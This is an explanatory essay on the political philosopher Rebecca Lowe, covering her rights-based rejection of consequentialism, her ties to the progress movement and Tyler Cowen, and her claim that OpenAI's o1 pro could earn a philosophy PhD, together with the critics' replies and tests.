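# Rebecca Lowe on AI, progress and technological optimism

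## Who Rebecca Lowe is and how she is connected to the progress movement

Rebecca Lowe is a political philosopher who writes mainly about freedom, rights and equality. She works at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, and publishes a Substack newsletter called "the ends don't justify the means". On artificial intelligence, she is known largely for a December 2024 post about discussing philosophy with o1, then a new language model from OpenAI. Language models, like those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. After the discussion, Lowe thought o1 could earn a doctorate in philosophy. The philosophy news site Daily Nous covered her post in *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024), which drew 123 comments, many of them scornful.

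Lowe rejects consequentialism, the moral theory that an act is right or wrong only because of the value of its results. So she can't rest her case on the argument that we should build AI because its benefits will outweigh its harms, as people this keen on AI often do. She holds a rights-based liberalism, in which people have moral rights that limit what anyone may do to them, even for good results. She is therefore an awkward fit for the label "technological optimist", which describes someone who thinks technology does much to make the good in human life outweigh the bad, or can be made to. Lowe could believe that as a description of how things tend to go, but on her premises it wouldn't settle what anyone is allowed to do.

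### Career and writing

Lowe is the daughter of the philosophers E.J. Lowe and Susan Lowe, and remembers growing up in a house with philosophy books up the staircases. Her first jobs were closer to politics. In February 2025, she said on Ben Yeoh's podcast Then Do Better that she had worked as a researcher for a Conservative MP while she was a master's student in London in 2008, and had joined the party because the job required it. She stood for Parliament as a Conservative in 2015, when she thought the party was fairly liberal on both social and economic questions. The experience left her disillusioned, and she decided that a lot of people in politics are there because they want power, and that she would rather be in a small room reading Quine.

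She still worked close to policy for a while. *Rebecca Lowe*, a biography from before her Mercatus years, lists her as a former director of FREER, a British think tank for economically and socially liberal ideas, and as a Senior Reader at the Canterbury Institute in Oxford. It also lists consulting work, including a period as research director at an investment company, and a paper on property rights in space for the Adam Smith Institute. Space has remained a sideline for her. According to The Planetary Society's *Rebecca Lowe*, she is "Consulting Space Philosopher" at the firm AstroAnalytica and has written on the value of space activity for the journal Economic Affairs.

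Her doctorate, from King's College London, was on moral property rights, or roughly what could give one person a better moral claim than another to things outside themselves. Explaining her choice of topic on Then Do Better, she called herself "naturally a capitalist" and said that capitalism is the system that leaves people most free and brings about the most good. But she wanted to find the best justification for property claims, and she thought it could not rest on good ends. So she can agree with an economist about which institutions to have and still think the economist's argument for them is bad.

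Lowe is Philosophy Senior Research Fellow and Director of Emerging Scholars at Mercatus, according to AdamSmithWorks' *Rebecca Lowe*. In *Reading, Writing, and Thinking about Freedom*, she says her work is 60 per cent reading and writing philosophy and 40 per cent running the programme for emerging scholars. She is working on two books, "Speaking Freely", about free speech, and "Freedom in Utopia". In the second, she considers what freedom would look like in the best possible society to explore how much room an account of the good leaves for freedom.

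She is not trying to publish in philosophy journals at the moment, because she thinks their general set-up "morally and intellectually lacking". She also assumes that AI will break the universities' monopoly on producing academic goods, and that blog posts will become more central to philosophy as a result. Her views on AI therefore appear in posts and conversations, where a claim often gets only a few sentences. AI is also only one of her subjects. Reletter's *the ends don't justify the means*, an index entry from mid-2026, records 114 issues of the newsletter, at about two a week. The latest were mostly reading lists, ranging from Robert Nozick on dying to a François Ozon film, plus a short talk on why she loves America.

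Her podcast, Working Definition, began in 2025. In each episode, she and a guest try to reach a rough definition of a philosophical concept. She told Juliette Sellgren in *How Definitions Change Debates* (Sellgren, 2025) that the main goal is "to get people doing philosophy", and that she wants non-philosophers to hear what that is like.

### The progress movement

The progress movement is a loose group of writers, researchers and builders who study why science, technology and living standards advance, and want them to advance faster. Its other name, "progress studies", comes from a 2019 article in The Atlantic by Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. They called for a new field to work out what progress is and how to get more of it.

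The first reaction was mostly bad. Lady Science's *Progress Studies and other Merry-Go-Rounds* accused the pair of writing in circles, as if studying progress were enough to produce it. Others pointed out that historians already studied progress and business schools already studied innovation. The blogger Scott Alexander attended the movement's first conference and discussed these complaints in a report, excerpted in Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2025*. He thought they missed that progress studies resembles gender studies, in that the studying gives a centre to a network of scientists, activists, entrepreneurs and journalists who want to change things. That seems right, and it means academic novelty is the wrong test of the movement's success.

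People in the progress movement worry mainly about stagnation. Jason Crawford, a former software engineer and startup founder who became the movement's chief organiser, argues in an exchange with Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk that technological and economic progress has slowed over roughly the last fifty years (Collier and Crawford, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*). He says that earlier inventive periods were brief and that the Industrial Revolution was the first to keep going. He concludes that progress is fragile and depends on people who push for it. He adds that some people join the movement to defend what he calls Enlightenment values, including reason, science, capitalism and liberty. That would be the easiest reason for a classical liberal like Lowe to join, though this is an inference from her general views and not something she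 has said.

Crawford founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that trains writers through a fellowship and runs a yearly conference at the Lighthaven campus in Berkeley, California. The institute's *Progress Conference 2024* reports that well over 200 people attended the first conference, on 18 and 19 October 2024. More than 350 came in October 2025. In *A culture of progress for the 21st century*, the institute said it expected about 400 at the third, on 8 to 11 October 2026. Attendees need an invitation, which anyone may apply for.

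The people who come have varied political views. Crawford's list of groups in the movement includes libertarian-leaning advocates of growth, left-leaning "supply-side progressives", campaigners for more housing, reformers of scientific institutions, and environmentalists who put their hopes in technology. The political analyst Ruy Teixeira, who attended in 2025 as an outsider, wrote in The Liberal Patriot that the movement was "loosely-organized" and more politically diverse than he was used to among Democrats with similar interests. The attendees don't share a moral theory either. Crawford, the movement's leading organiser, says he is neither a utilitarian nor an altruist, so Lowe's objection to consequentialism would not set her apart from him.

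It does set her apart from much of effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Effective altruists and progress people overlap socially, but they differ in how far they trust calculations. As Crawford describes it, effective altruists will often follow an estimate of expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability) even when the answer is counterintuitive, while progress people are suspicious of such estimates and would rather back talented people with strange ideas.

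This matters most for AI. Effective altruists have worked extensively on catastrophic AI risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They tend to think that people can and should estimate its probability. Crawford says that progress people are more likely to refuse because there are too many unknown unknowns. Collier shares some of his doubts about the numbers but thinks that refusing goes too far. She replies that the arguments for worry concern technologies that already exist and how they might develop over years or decades, and that treating all of this as unknowable would mean giving up on predicting AI at all.

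Crawford and Collier are closer on what to do. Crawford wants developers to test models thoroughly before release and monitor them afterwards, and he wants society to strengthen its defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, whatever their source. He opposes licences for AI chips or training runs, and any new agency that would have to approve models before release. Collier stresses steering, which means speeding up protective technologies, such as better computer security, so that they arrive before dangerous ones. Crawford agrees that steering is possible in principle, but complains that people rarely say how to do it in a particular field. He thinks that without such detail, calls for steering become general calls to slow down or stop.

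The movements overlap. Alexander expected to meet accelerationists at the 2024 conference, but most of the people he talked to were worried about safety. He thought they supported AI anyway out of "some generic loyalty to Progress". The 2025 programme was more optimistic. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave a keynote, one track was about how AI could improve the world, and another was about longer lives as a way "to extend human flourishing". Flourishing usually means that a person's life is going well as a whole, which includes freedom, understanding and relationships as well as income and health.

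### Her links to the movement

Lowe's most solid connection to the progress movement is her employer, Mercatus. She was a senior research fellow there by October 2025, and the progress conference billed Cowen as a Mercatus speaker in both 2025 and 2026. But Mercatus works on many subjects, and it was not among the co-hosts that the Roots of Progress Institute announced for the first conference or its seven partners for the third. Lowe's job makes her a colleague of Cowen, one of the movement's founders, but little more can be inferred from it.

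Cowen himself is the stronger link. He was drawing attention to her writing by December 2024, since Daily Nous credits him as its source for her post about o1. Two months later, on Then Do Better, Yeoh referred to Cowen as "someone we both know", and Lowe said she had read part of his book *The Age of the Infovore* over Christmas and thought it excellent. After Lowe said that nobody can be a bit of a consequentialist, Yeoh told her that Cowen describes himself as two-thirds utilitarian and suggested that she challenge him on it.

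In August 2025 Cowen appeared on Working Definition to discuss freedom. He then recommended the episode on his blog, in Marginal Revolution's *Philosophy of freedom podcast with philosopher Rebecca Lowe*, and linked to her newsletter and podcast. In the passages he excerpted, Cowen was content to work with the familiar ideas of negative freedom (nobody interferes with you) and positive freedom (you are actually able to do things), without pursuing the deeper theory. Lowe worried that negative accounts neglect the person who is acting freely. Near the end Cowen said that they want to defend roughly the same societies, but that she bases her defence on a metaphysics of freedom while he uses "a minimum of metaphysics". The exchange is good evidence of an intellectual friendship but weaker evidence of a shared programme, because the excerpts don't discuss growth, invention or AI.

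Lowe was not one of the sixty or so speakers at the October 2025 conference, although its AI track covered how to secure free speech in a world with AI, which is close to the theme of one of her books. She may have been in the audience, since the institute did not publish its full guest list. The conference she mentioned to Sellgren at the end of that month was a different one, on Milton Friedman. When the institute advertised the 2026 event, it highlighted five speakers, including Cowen but not Lowe. Her biographies at AdamSmithWorks and The Planetary Society mention no talk, article or fellowship for a progress organisation.

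Neither Lowe nor any progress organisation appears to have called her a member of the movement. Membership may not mean much anyway, since the movement is loose and offers only a conference and a fellowship to join. Crawford's test is whether someone believes that science, technology and economic growth are good and that we should have more of them. Plenty of people who have never heard of progress studies would pass it, and Lowe, who defends capitalism and delights in ChatGPT, probably would too. Her remark on Then Do Better that she is "not naturally a joiner" was about party politics and work away-days, so it is a poor guide to what she thinks of Crawford's project.

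## Whether progress means growth, freedom or flourishing

Lowe doesn't appear to have published a definition of progress. Lowe (2026) comes closest in *the most underrated policy area?*, where she says people committed to liberal ideals should want space policy experts to focus on values including "peace, innovation, and the welfare of all living things". Her list is for one field, so it can't serve as a definition, but income is notably absent from it.

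The progress movement's founding article, by Collison and Cowen, defined progress as the "combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has transformed lives and raised living standards over the past couple of centuries (quoted in *Progress Studies*, 2019). This definition covers what happened, but not why more of it would be good or what anyone may do to get it. Cowen took up those questions in his book *Stubborn Attachments*, the most developed moral argument for growth from the movement's founders.

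### Cowen's argument for growth

Cowen summarised the book in an essay for Cato Unbound (2019). He begins with a standard problem in moral philosophy, which is how to weigh gains against losses when most policies help some people and hurt others. He finds the weighing easy when he compares much richer societies with much poorer ones. Life in Denmark is better than life in Burkina Faso for virtually everyone, he argues, and better now than it was in 1930. If a much wealthier society is better in this way, we can endorse the choices that lead to it, namely those that raise the rate of sustainable growth.

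Compounding makes small differences in that rate matter a great deal. After a century, an economy growing at 2 per cent a year is 7.2 times its starting size, while one growing at 1 per cent is 2.7 times its starting size. Cowen says that two extra percentage points of annual growth would make income three times what it would otherwise have been after 55.5 years. He also says that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have ended the period with Mexico's standard of living.

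The argument also depends on how much weight future well-being gets. Someone who discounted it by 3 per cent a year would count a benefit a century away at about a nineteenth of its size, and most of the case for growth would disappear. Cowen replies that gains and losses don't matter less just because they are distant. He doesn't insist on a discount rate of exactly zero, but he thinks the chance of a much better and lasting future should carry decisive weight now.

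Cowen argues for increasing a kind of wealth that includes leisure and environmental sustainability, not just GDP. He says that richer societies also have more creativity and kinder workplaces. His case for growth depends on these other goods. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's happiness, a century of growth at 2 per cent brings almost three doublings and a century at 1 per cent brings almost one and a half. That is a much smaller gap than the one between incomes that are 7.2 and 2.7 times as high as at the start. Cowen says that a utilitarian, who counts only happiness or well-being, has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth once people are comfortable. He thinks that a pluralist, who also values truth, beauty and justice, has much stronger reasons.

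Cowen admits the argument could fail if progress tends to reverse itself, because then there would be no lasting gains to compound. He also concedes that it gives little guidance on what humans owe to animals, some of whom have fared very badly because of growth.

Crawford thinks growth is good because of what it does for human lives. In *Reply to Progress, Humanism, Agency*, he defends "human well-being as the standard of value" and says he left the phrase open on purpose, because people in the movement disagree about how to interpret well-being. Utilitarianism is one option among several, and someone could accept Crawford's view while holding almost any theory of what a good life is. The economics blog Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026) gives a list that would fit his view: longer lives, rising living standards, education, leisure, safety, and the time and money to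 build a community with family and friends.

### Lowe's objection to consequentialism

None of this would satisfy Lowe as it stands, since a longer list of good results is still a list of results. She told Yeoh on Then Do Better that her views on how to treat people and other living things come down to something like "basic equal moral respect". Her example was meat. Suppose that an animal has the best possible life and then dies without suffering. Someone who cares only about suffering has little left to complain of. Lowe still thinks it wrong to eat the animal, because it is disrespectful to consume the body of a creature that was once alive. (She eats meat anyway and calls this a failing.)

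Yeoh pressed her on healthcare. British health economists compare treatments by the years of good-quality life each one provides. On Yeoh's rough figures, saving a premature baby might cost half a million pounds, while a year of life for someone with diabetes might cost £20,000 to £30,000. Lowe accepted that somebody has to decide how to spend limited resources. She would start with urgent need and perhaps, when two people have the same injury, with who arrived first. But she was "deeply skeptical of assigning value in a bigger sense for lives", and said she found it revolting to claim that an 86-year-old's life has less value than a 17-year-old's.

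Lowe gave two objections to consequentialism itself. One is that it permits, and sometimes demands, morally repugnant acts, because if only results matter, a terrible act becomes a duty whenever it would produce the best result. Many consequentialists accept this and reply that such situations are rare. But Lowe objects to what the theory would count as right if such a situation arose, however rare it is.

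Her other objection is that nobody can be "a little bit of a consequentialist". She credits the philosopher Stuart Hampshire with a similar view. Consequentialism is a complete theory of what makes acts right, so a person can't apply it to one policy problem and then switch to rights for the next. Lowe and a consequentialist friend may agree that it is wrong to enjoy killing a mosquito, but she will still think the friend's argument is bad.

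She has changed her own opinions to fit this rule. She told Sellgren that she was once more sympathetic to deterrence as a justification for punishment, but gave it up when she decided that it rested on consequentialist reasoning. She now thinks that prison may sometimes be justified as defence, which she distinguishes from punishment. Evidence that harsh sentences reduce crime would not change her mind. It seems to follow, though she hasn't said so, that showing that a policy raises growth would not be enough to justify it either.

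### Freedom as acting of one's own accord

Lowe told Sellgren that to be free is to be able to do things "of your own accord", which involves deliberating, choosing and then acting on the choice. She therefore objects to defining freedom as the absence of coercion. It makes no sense to talk of coercing a stone, because coercion is bad for what it does to someone who could otherwise have acted freely. A definition that mentions only coercion leaves out why coercion matters.

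Lowe also separates freedom from getting what one wants. She wants a doughnut almost every time somebody offers her one, but often declines. Declining is a free act even though it frustrates a desire. Higher incomes mostly let people satisfy more of their desires, so on Lowe's account growth doesn't automatically make them freer.

Lowe's most controversial claim is that there is always some value in acting freely, even when the act is horrible, as when someone freely tortures a cat. She says one can separate the value of doing something freely from the value of the thing done. She doesn't say that the torture has any value, or that the freedom makes up for it. A critic could reply that the freedom makes the torture worse, since we blame people more for cruelty they chose. Lowe could agree about the blame and keep her claim, but she would then need to explain what the value consists in. In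 the conversation with Sellgren, she mostly just accepts the example's uncomfortable implication.

Lowe's way of sorting obstacles to speaking freely is more useful for thinking about technology. A person may lack the capacity to speak, perhaps because of a broken jaw. They may be able to speak but lack the opportunity to reach their listener, because the listener is in another country and they have no mobile phone. Or they may have both capacity and opportunity but stay silent because someone is pointing a gun at them. A phone removes the second obstacle but not the third. So on Lowe's account new technology can make people freer without making them richer, but people with excellent phones may still be too frightened to speak. This application to progress is an inference from her categories, which she devised for a book about free speech.

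Cowen is less interested in such distinctions. In the 2025 podcast discussion excerpted by Marginal Revolution, he guessed that one could list 57 kinds of freedom, but thought negative and positive freedom were by far the most important because people can try to build them into political systems. If a society manages those two reasonably well, he "wouldn't be too fussy about the others". Lowe suggested that what he called positive freedom might be her agent-focused kind. Cowen's approach is probably more practical for someone designing a constitution, but it helps less when growth and freedom conflict, because then one needs to know why freedom matters and how much.

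Lowe's premises allow her to welcome growth, but not to treat it as a justification for any policy that produces it. For example, a government might be able to raise growth by forcing a village off its land to build a dam. Cowen's framework would rule out the project if it violated an absolute right, but otherwise growth would count heavily in its favour. He says little about which rights are absolute, and calls the idea "a kind of placeholder" in his argument. Lowe would have to begin with what the government owes the villagers, and the expected growth could not settle that. How much she and Cowen differ in practice therefore depends on how many rights he would treat as absolute.

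### Why she values space exploration

Lowe has said most about the worth of a technology when discussing space. In *Locke, liberty, and the pursuit of happiness (in space)*, Dreier (2025) asked her how to value things that nobody can measure. She called cost-benefit analysis a "helpful heuristic" but said that we can't assess some things that way, or can't yet, and wondered whether AI might change this. She also said that it would be wrong to assess other things that way even if we could. She considers the pursuit of knowledge an objective good, whose value doesn't depend on how many people want it, and she thinks that people in every age have been interested in looking up at the stars.

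She cares about the economics too. In her 2026 essay, she mentions falling launch costs and a forecast, which she calls among the most extreme, that the space economy could be worth $2.3 trillion by 2035. She complains, as many in the progress movement do, that burdensome and outdated regulation holds back space entrepreneurs. But in the same essay she also asks liberals to think about keeping peace in space and behaving well towards any living things we find there. It would be hard to explain in terms of growth why our behaviour towards those creatures matters, unless they turned out to be useful.

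Her proposal for property on the moon combines the two sides. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How to allocate space rights?* (2024), she suggests that individuals and groups compete for temporary rights to plots. Holders would keep all the profit from permitted uses and pay a rent that varied with supply and demand, an idea she takes from Henry George, the nineteenth-century economist who wanted to tax the value of land. The rent would go into a fund to help more people compete. Holders would get part of their rent back if their use of the land helped reduce poverty or supported conservation. These conditions adapt John Locke's requirements that people who take things from nature leave "enough and as good" for others and let nothing spoil.

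### Whether her view can make use of good results

The rebates pay people for producing good results, which looks awkward for someone who thinks consequentialist arguments are always bad. Her remark that capitalism brings about the most good looks awkward too. In Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights*, she also credited well-defined, dependable property rights with making human lives much better.

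Most of this is consistent, because one can deny that *only* results make acts right and still think that results matter. Lowe's argument about land on the moon starts from other people's claims on land that nobody made, and reducing poverty earns a rebate because it is a way to meet those claims. A doctor who owes care to every patient needs to know what treatments cost in order to provide it. The sentence about property rights and welfare can be true and worth saying even if welfare isn't what makes property legitimate.

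Public spending on exploration is a harder case for Lowe. She told Dreier that exploration has "massive positive externalities", meaning benefits to people who take no part in it, and that she would have to answer those who would rather spend the money on the National Health Service. She thinks humankind's exploration of space is very easy to justify despite the cost, but finds a separate British space programme harder to defend. This sounds like weighing one set of results against another. Lowe responds by appealing to the common good. Following the legal philosopher John Finnis, she holds that individual rights are part of the common good, so the two don't conflict. That may be right, but a finance minister with one budget still has to choose between a telescope and a hospital, and Lowe hasn't shown how to make that choice without comparing how much good each would do.

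A similar point weakens her case against mixed views. Yeoh reported that Cowen calls himself two-thirds utilitarian, which sounds like what Lowe says is impossible. In his essay on the book, however, Cowen says he is a pluralist and "not a utilitarian or even a pure consequentialist", although he calls the book mostly consequentialist. He treats rights as limits and pursues good results within them. Lowe is right that nobody can coherently believe both that only results matter and that some rights hold whatever the results, but Cowen doesn't believe that only results matter. Her argument works against the label Yeoh reported but not against Cowen's actual position, which looks quite like her own use of costs within moral limits.

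Mercatus has publicised an argument that may suit Lowe better. In *We Must Always Pursue Economic Growth*, Brian Kogelmann argues that growth tends to happen by itself under certain conditions, that we have moral reasons to keep those conditions whatever their effect on growth, and that stopping growth would mean interfering with them. He doesn't claim that more growth is always better. If the conditions include secure property and free exchange, Lowe could defend a growing economy without appealing to its results.

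*Must We Always Pursue Economic Growth?*, a reply to Kogelmann, objects that this doesn't establish an obligation to pursue growth. The objection seems correct, because a duty not to stop people from trading and inventing isn't a duty to make them richer, and it gives no reason to choose 2 per cent growth over 1 per cent when both are permissible. Liberals have long disagreed about whether such a reason exists. Mill looked forward to an economy that had stopped growing while culture and the art of living kept improving. Liberal Currents' *Degrowth* reports that the political philosopher Julie Rose treats growth as separate from promoting freedom and well-being. Lowe's premises neither require nor rule out Rose's view.

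### Lindsey's call for a fuller theory

In April 2026 the same question divided people who favour progress. The writer Brink Lindsey starts from Keynes's 1930 prediction that within a century most people in rich countries would have plenty, and would then face their "permanent problem" of how to use their freedom. Kabaservice and Lindsey (2026) discuss this prediction in *From material abundance to mass flourishing, with Brink Lindsey*, and Lindsey has written a book about it. According to an unsigned summary in Personal Learnings' *The Permanent Problem*, he argued in his essay *The progress movement needs a better theory of progress* that the movement measures better means and ignores better ends, so it can't tell a good future from the comfortable dystopia of *Brave New World*.

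Geoffrey Manne's reply, *Grow the Pie, Skip the Sermon* (International Center for Law & Economics), quotes Lindsey's hope for a "fuller conception of progress" that would promote "spiritual welfare". Manne thinks this would pull the movement in the wrong direction, and that the intellectual tradition behind it has a troubling recent record in policy. As his title suggests, he would rather the movement stuck to creating wealth. Lindsey answered in June with *The limits of liberal neutrality*, an essay in *The Permanent Problem*. Neutrality here is the principle that a liberal state should not favour one idea of the good life over another.

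Manne has a point that a movement can agree on wealth more easily than on what is good for the soul. But his advice works only while wealth and the good life go together, and Lindsey complains that they have begun to diverge in rich countries.

Lowe has not joined this dispute, and her premises support both sides. She is not neutral about value. When Dreier described a man who had disdainfully refused to touch a piece of Mars, she said that people's preferences are sometimes "really bad and wrong". But she also believes that there are infinitely many ways to live a good life, that nobody has a duty to care about space, and that choosing freely has value even when the choice is poor. Those beliefs would make her wary of any programme to improve people's spiritual welfare for them. Yet she is willing to have taxpayers who don't care about space help pay for exploring it, partly because knowledge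 is good in itself, which is a reason a strict defender of neutrality could not accept.

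## What Lowe thinks AI is good for, and what her critics reply

Lowe values AI mainly as something to talk philosophy with, though she wasn't an early enthusiast. In a comment at Daily Nous, she said she had found earlier versions of ChatGPT so much worse that she chose not to use them. She changed her mind with o1 pro, a stronger form of o1 that OpenAI sold for $200 a month. Much better models have come out since, so her December 2024 post is out of date on what AI can do, but it is still her best-known account of what AI is good for.

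### How she talks philosophy with a model

Marginal Revolution's *Why you should be talking with gpt about philosophy* quotes Lowe listing subjects she tried with o1 pro, including Zeno's paradoxes, scepticism, causality, humour and the difference between the good and the right. She tried to get the model to convert her to aesthetic expressivism, roughly the view that calling a painting beautiful expresses a feeling about it rather than describing it. She also had it play the Oxford philosopher P.F. Strawson and answer her objections to his essay "Freedom and Resentment".

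She concluded that the model "could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic". She said many of her discussions with professional philosophers had been much less philosophical, though many others had been much more so. She also said the model still made mistakes and that she wouldn't trust it for important exegesis (establishing what a philosopher's text means).

Her method starts with treating the model as an equal by asking for its views rather than a summary. To go deeper, the user asks it to play a particular philosopher, or someone with a particular view, and to argue with that person as itself, as the user and as other people. Lowe also advised users to push back. She warned that the model could contradict itself within a few lines, but said it would accept the criticism and improve its answer.

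In many ways her best conversation involved two versions of Robert Nozick, the American philosopher who defended a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). One was the real Nozick, who died in 2002, and the other was an imaginary Nozick who is still alive and, according to the model, has become a "hardcore democrat". In both roles the model argued against itself and against its own picture of Lowe. The topic was "catastrophic moral horror", a phrase from Nozick's book. Nozick held that rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of good ends, but he avoided saying whether anyone may violate them to prevent a catastrophe. The answer matters to Lowe because if she allows an exception, she has to explain why it isn't consequentialist, and if she doesn't, she has to accept the catastrophe.

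The imaginary Nozick left no writings for the model to repeat. An argument can be good whoever makes it, so it matters less that nobody can check whether he would have said what the model wrote for him.

Lowe's advice makes more sense given what other philosophers disliked about language models at the time. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 21 professional philosophers, who found the models too neutral and too servile to help much with critical thinking. Lowe's suggestions of asking for the model's own views, or giving it a part to play, are sensible remedies for neutrality. Pushing back does less to fix servility. Lowe admired how readily the model accepted criticism, and said we could all learn from it. But a model that accepts good objections may also accept bad ones, and users will notice only if they can already tell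 the difference.

Two months later, on Then Do Better, Lowe called ChatGPT "increasingly a very good philosopher". She used "philosopher" to mean someone who applies a certain approach to a certain set of questions. She compared people who wouldn't pay for the expensive version to people who turn down eternal life because it would cost half their wealth. She admitted this was slightly circular, since people couldn't know what the model was worth without trying it.

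### The tests at Daily Nous

Few of the critics at Daily Nous had tried o1 pro. Bryan Frances posted an answer from ChatGPT that confused true belief with justified belief, but he had got it in December 2022, two years earlier, from a far weaker model. Rob Hughes suggested asking any language model how a man, a boat and a goat could cross a river safely. Several free models gave him complicated answers with multiple trips, as if he had asked the old riddle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. When another commenter showed that o1 got it right, Hughes paid $20 for a subscription and tried more altered riddles. He asked o1 how to get exactly 4 litres of water with a 4-litre jug, a 5-litre jug and a tap. Its answer was to fill the 5-litre jug and pour from it into the 4-litre jug, though he could have filled the 4-litre jug straight from the tap.

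Another commenter objected that these were trick questions, and that Lowe had claimed only that the model was good at philosophy when people asked about it normally. This is a fair reply, but the riddles are still relevant because philosophers often change one detail of a familiar case, and a model that mistakes the new case for the old one will miss the point.

A better test was about the work of E.J. Lowe, Rebecca's father, who sorted everything that exists into four categories. Kinds and attributes are universals, which many things can share, while substances and modes are particulars. A particular apple is a substance, and *apple* is its kind. Redness in general is an attribute, and that apple's own redness is a mode.

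A commenter called "Not (yet) convinced" asked the free version of ChatGPT about this theory and got wrong answers until he supplied the right one. Kenneth, a defender of Lowe's post, then shared a transcript from a paid version, which several people thought was better. The transcript reported an objection that the categories depend on one another in a circle, but a commenter named David pointed out that the dependence it described ran only one way, from attributes to modes to substances to kinds. The transcript also included the criticism that E.J. Lowe had neglected time, although he had written about it.

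Kenneth fed David's complaints back to the model. Its revised objections included the question of whether one apple's redness is a separate mode from another's, or whether both are instances of one universal. On E.J. Lowe's theory both are true, so this isn't an objection. Kenneth never said which paid version he had used, so the exchange isn't a reliable test of o1 pro.

"Not (yet) convinced" concluded more generally that he might eventually get something close to doctoral work out of the model, but only by correcting its mistakes along the way, which he could do because he was already an expert. This is harder for Lowe to answer than the riddles, because her method depends on the user to catch the model's contradictions. She has a doctorate in philosophy and a habit of thinking up objections to what people tell her. Someone without either would probably have had a worse conversation and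 might not have noticed.

The same commenter couldn't see how a model could deserve a PhD if nobody should trust it to interpret a text. Nicolas Delon replied that Lowe was talking about the reasoning a competent user could draw out of the model, and that nobody had claimed it would write a dissertation by itself. This reading makes her claim more plausible, but it doesn't fit her words very well, because "any philosophical topic" includes the history of philosophy, where much of the work is interpreting texts.

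*Doctor gpt*, a reply on another philosophy blog, gives three reasons for calling the PhD claim ridiculous. Chatbots do best over short stretches, when a person can nudge them along, and a thesis is long. Treating a chatbot as an equal lulls the user into believing that it is one, as happened with Eliza, an early program that some users became quite intimate with. And even a passable thesis wouldn't be surprising, because the training data includes real theses that a model might echo. The first reason is weaker now, because models have become much better at long tasks. The point about Eliza still holds, because Lowe judged the model's ability by conversations that she had deliberately made as immersive as possible, and it's hard to assess work well while immersed in it.

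Attempts to have AI write philosophy without a human expert help show how much the expert contributes. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, told the Daily Nous thread that he was trying to get a committee of language models to write a philosophy paper on its own. His attempts with o1 had been "fairly disastrous", because it built technical frameworks that made no sense and invented theorems. He banned technical topics and switched to Claude, Anthropic's model. Turner (2025) reports in *Deep Thinking in an Age of Artificial Thought* that Levinstein and his colleague Kevin Scharp were by then using over 50 calls to various AI systems to try to produce one publishable paper, and said they hadn't yet succeeded. So around the time of Lowe's post, models could take part in a good philosophical conversation but could not reliably produce philosophical work alone.

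### Understanding through one's own effort

The most useful support for Lowe in the thread came from Daniel Greco, who thought the PhD claim was hyperbole but agreed with her general point. He was writing about a book for a symposium, so he uploaded it to GPT-4o, an ordinary ChatGPT model, with a few paragraphs of his own reactions. The model mostly paraphrased what he had written, and he didn't think its suggested objections were worth using, but reading them gave him another idea for how to frame the discussion. He compared the model to a diligent and patient colleague who isn't particularly inspired.

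Greco did the thinking, and the model made it easier to keep going. Lowe says something similar on Then Do Better, where she promises massive benefits to people who are interested in philosophy and "willing to put in the philosophical work". She calls philosophy a way of life, and told Daily Nous that she really values being able to talk about it whenever she wants. This suggests, although she hasn't put it in these terms, that AI could contribute to human flourishing through the understanding a person gains by working something out. A model that simply supplied the answer would not provide that understanding.

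An essay in Life & Letters (2026), a University of Texas magazine, considers the same good in terms of discovery. The writer grew up believing that figuring something out was one way to live well, and admired Amundsen and Scott, who reached the South Pole a month after Amundsen did. If the value lies in being first, AI threatens it, because people may increasingly find themselves in Scott's position. The benefit Lowe describes is less threatened, because a student who finally understands Zeno's paradoxes gains something even though thousands of people understood them earlier.

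In August 2026 Brian Leiter's blog published a fierce attack by the philosopher Dan Kaufman on philosophers who use AI in their research. It doesn't name Lowe. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman says the enthusiasts think philosophy is about collecting truths, so it doesn't matter who or what finds them. He replies that philosophers have disagreed about all the big questions for millennia and will never agree on what those truths are. He thinks philosophy is more like literature, because it expresses a particular person's outlook and voice. He also argues that software can't help with beauty, value or obligation, because it can't feel or care about anything.

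Much of this doesn't apply to Lowe, who wants conversation and doesn't judge it by how many truths it produces. One of Leiter's readers made her case while agreeing with Kaufman, arguing that even if philosophy aims at truths, philosophers may gain something by grasping them through their own work, and that this could outweigh the efficiency of handing the work to a model. Lowe could accept this and add that a person can use a model in doing that work.

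Kaufman's complaint about company is more relevant to her. He says that philosophers at universities with perhaps two dozen colleagues to talk to have decided to work "alone in a room with Claude or ChatGPT". Lowe still discusses philosophy with people on her podcast. But she likes the model partly because it is always available, and a person who got used to that might find colleagues slow and inconvenient.

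Disputes like this tend to be about more than the tool. In Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers' Discussion of AI*, ChatGPT compared philosophers' comments on a research tool called PhilLit with its own predictions. It had predicted a debate about method, but many commenters worried about academic identity and the point of intellectual life.

### Universities and the age of philosophy

Lowe expects AI to change who does philosophy and where. In her interview about reading and writing, she assumes that AI will break the universities' monopoly on academic goods, but she doesn't say which goods she means. Universities supply several together, including research, teaching, expert conversation and degrees. o1 pro gave Lowe some of the conversation for $200 a month, but it couldn't give anyone a degree, which may be what many students are paying for.

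Her prediction that blogging will become more central to philosophy seems to follow from this. Academics publish in journals partly because universities reward them for it, so people who can do serious work without a university have less reason to publish there. A reader of the interview added that a journal takes 18 to 24 months to respond, while readers of a blog reply in days. Lowe's post on o1 pro drew careful criticism from specialists, but also a good deal of argument about models she hadn't used, so it only partly supports the case for blogging.

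Kevin Munger is more confident about universities, and says in *Saving Academics from Themselves* that they will survive AI, though we may not like what they become. He cites Scott Alexander's remark that the hardest problem for any social technology is getting users, which universities already have. Lowe could agree, because an institution can survive losing a monopoly.

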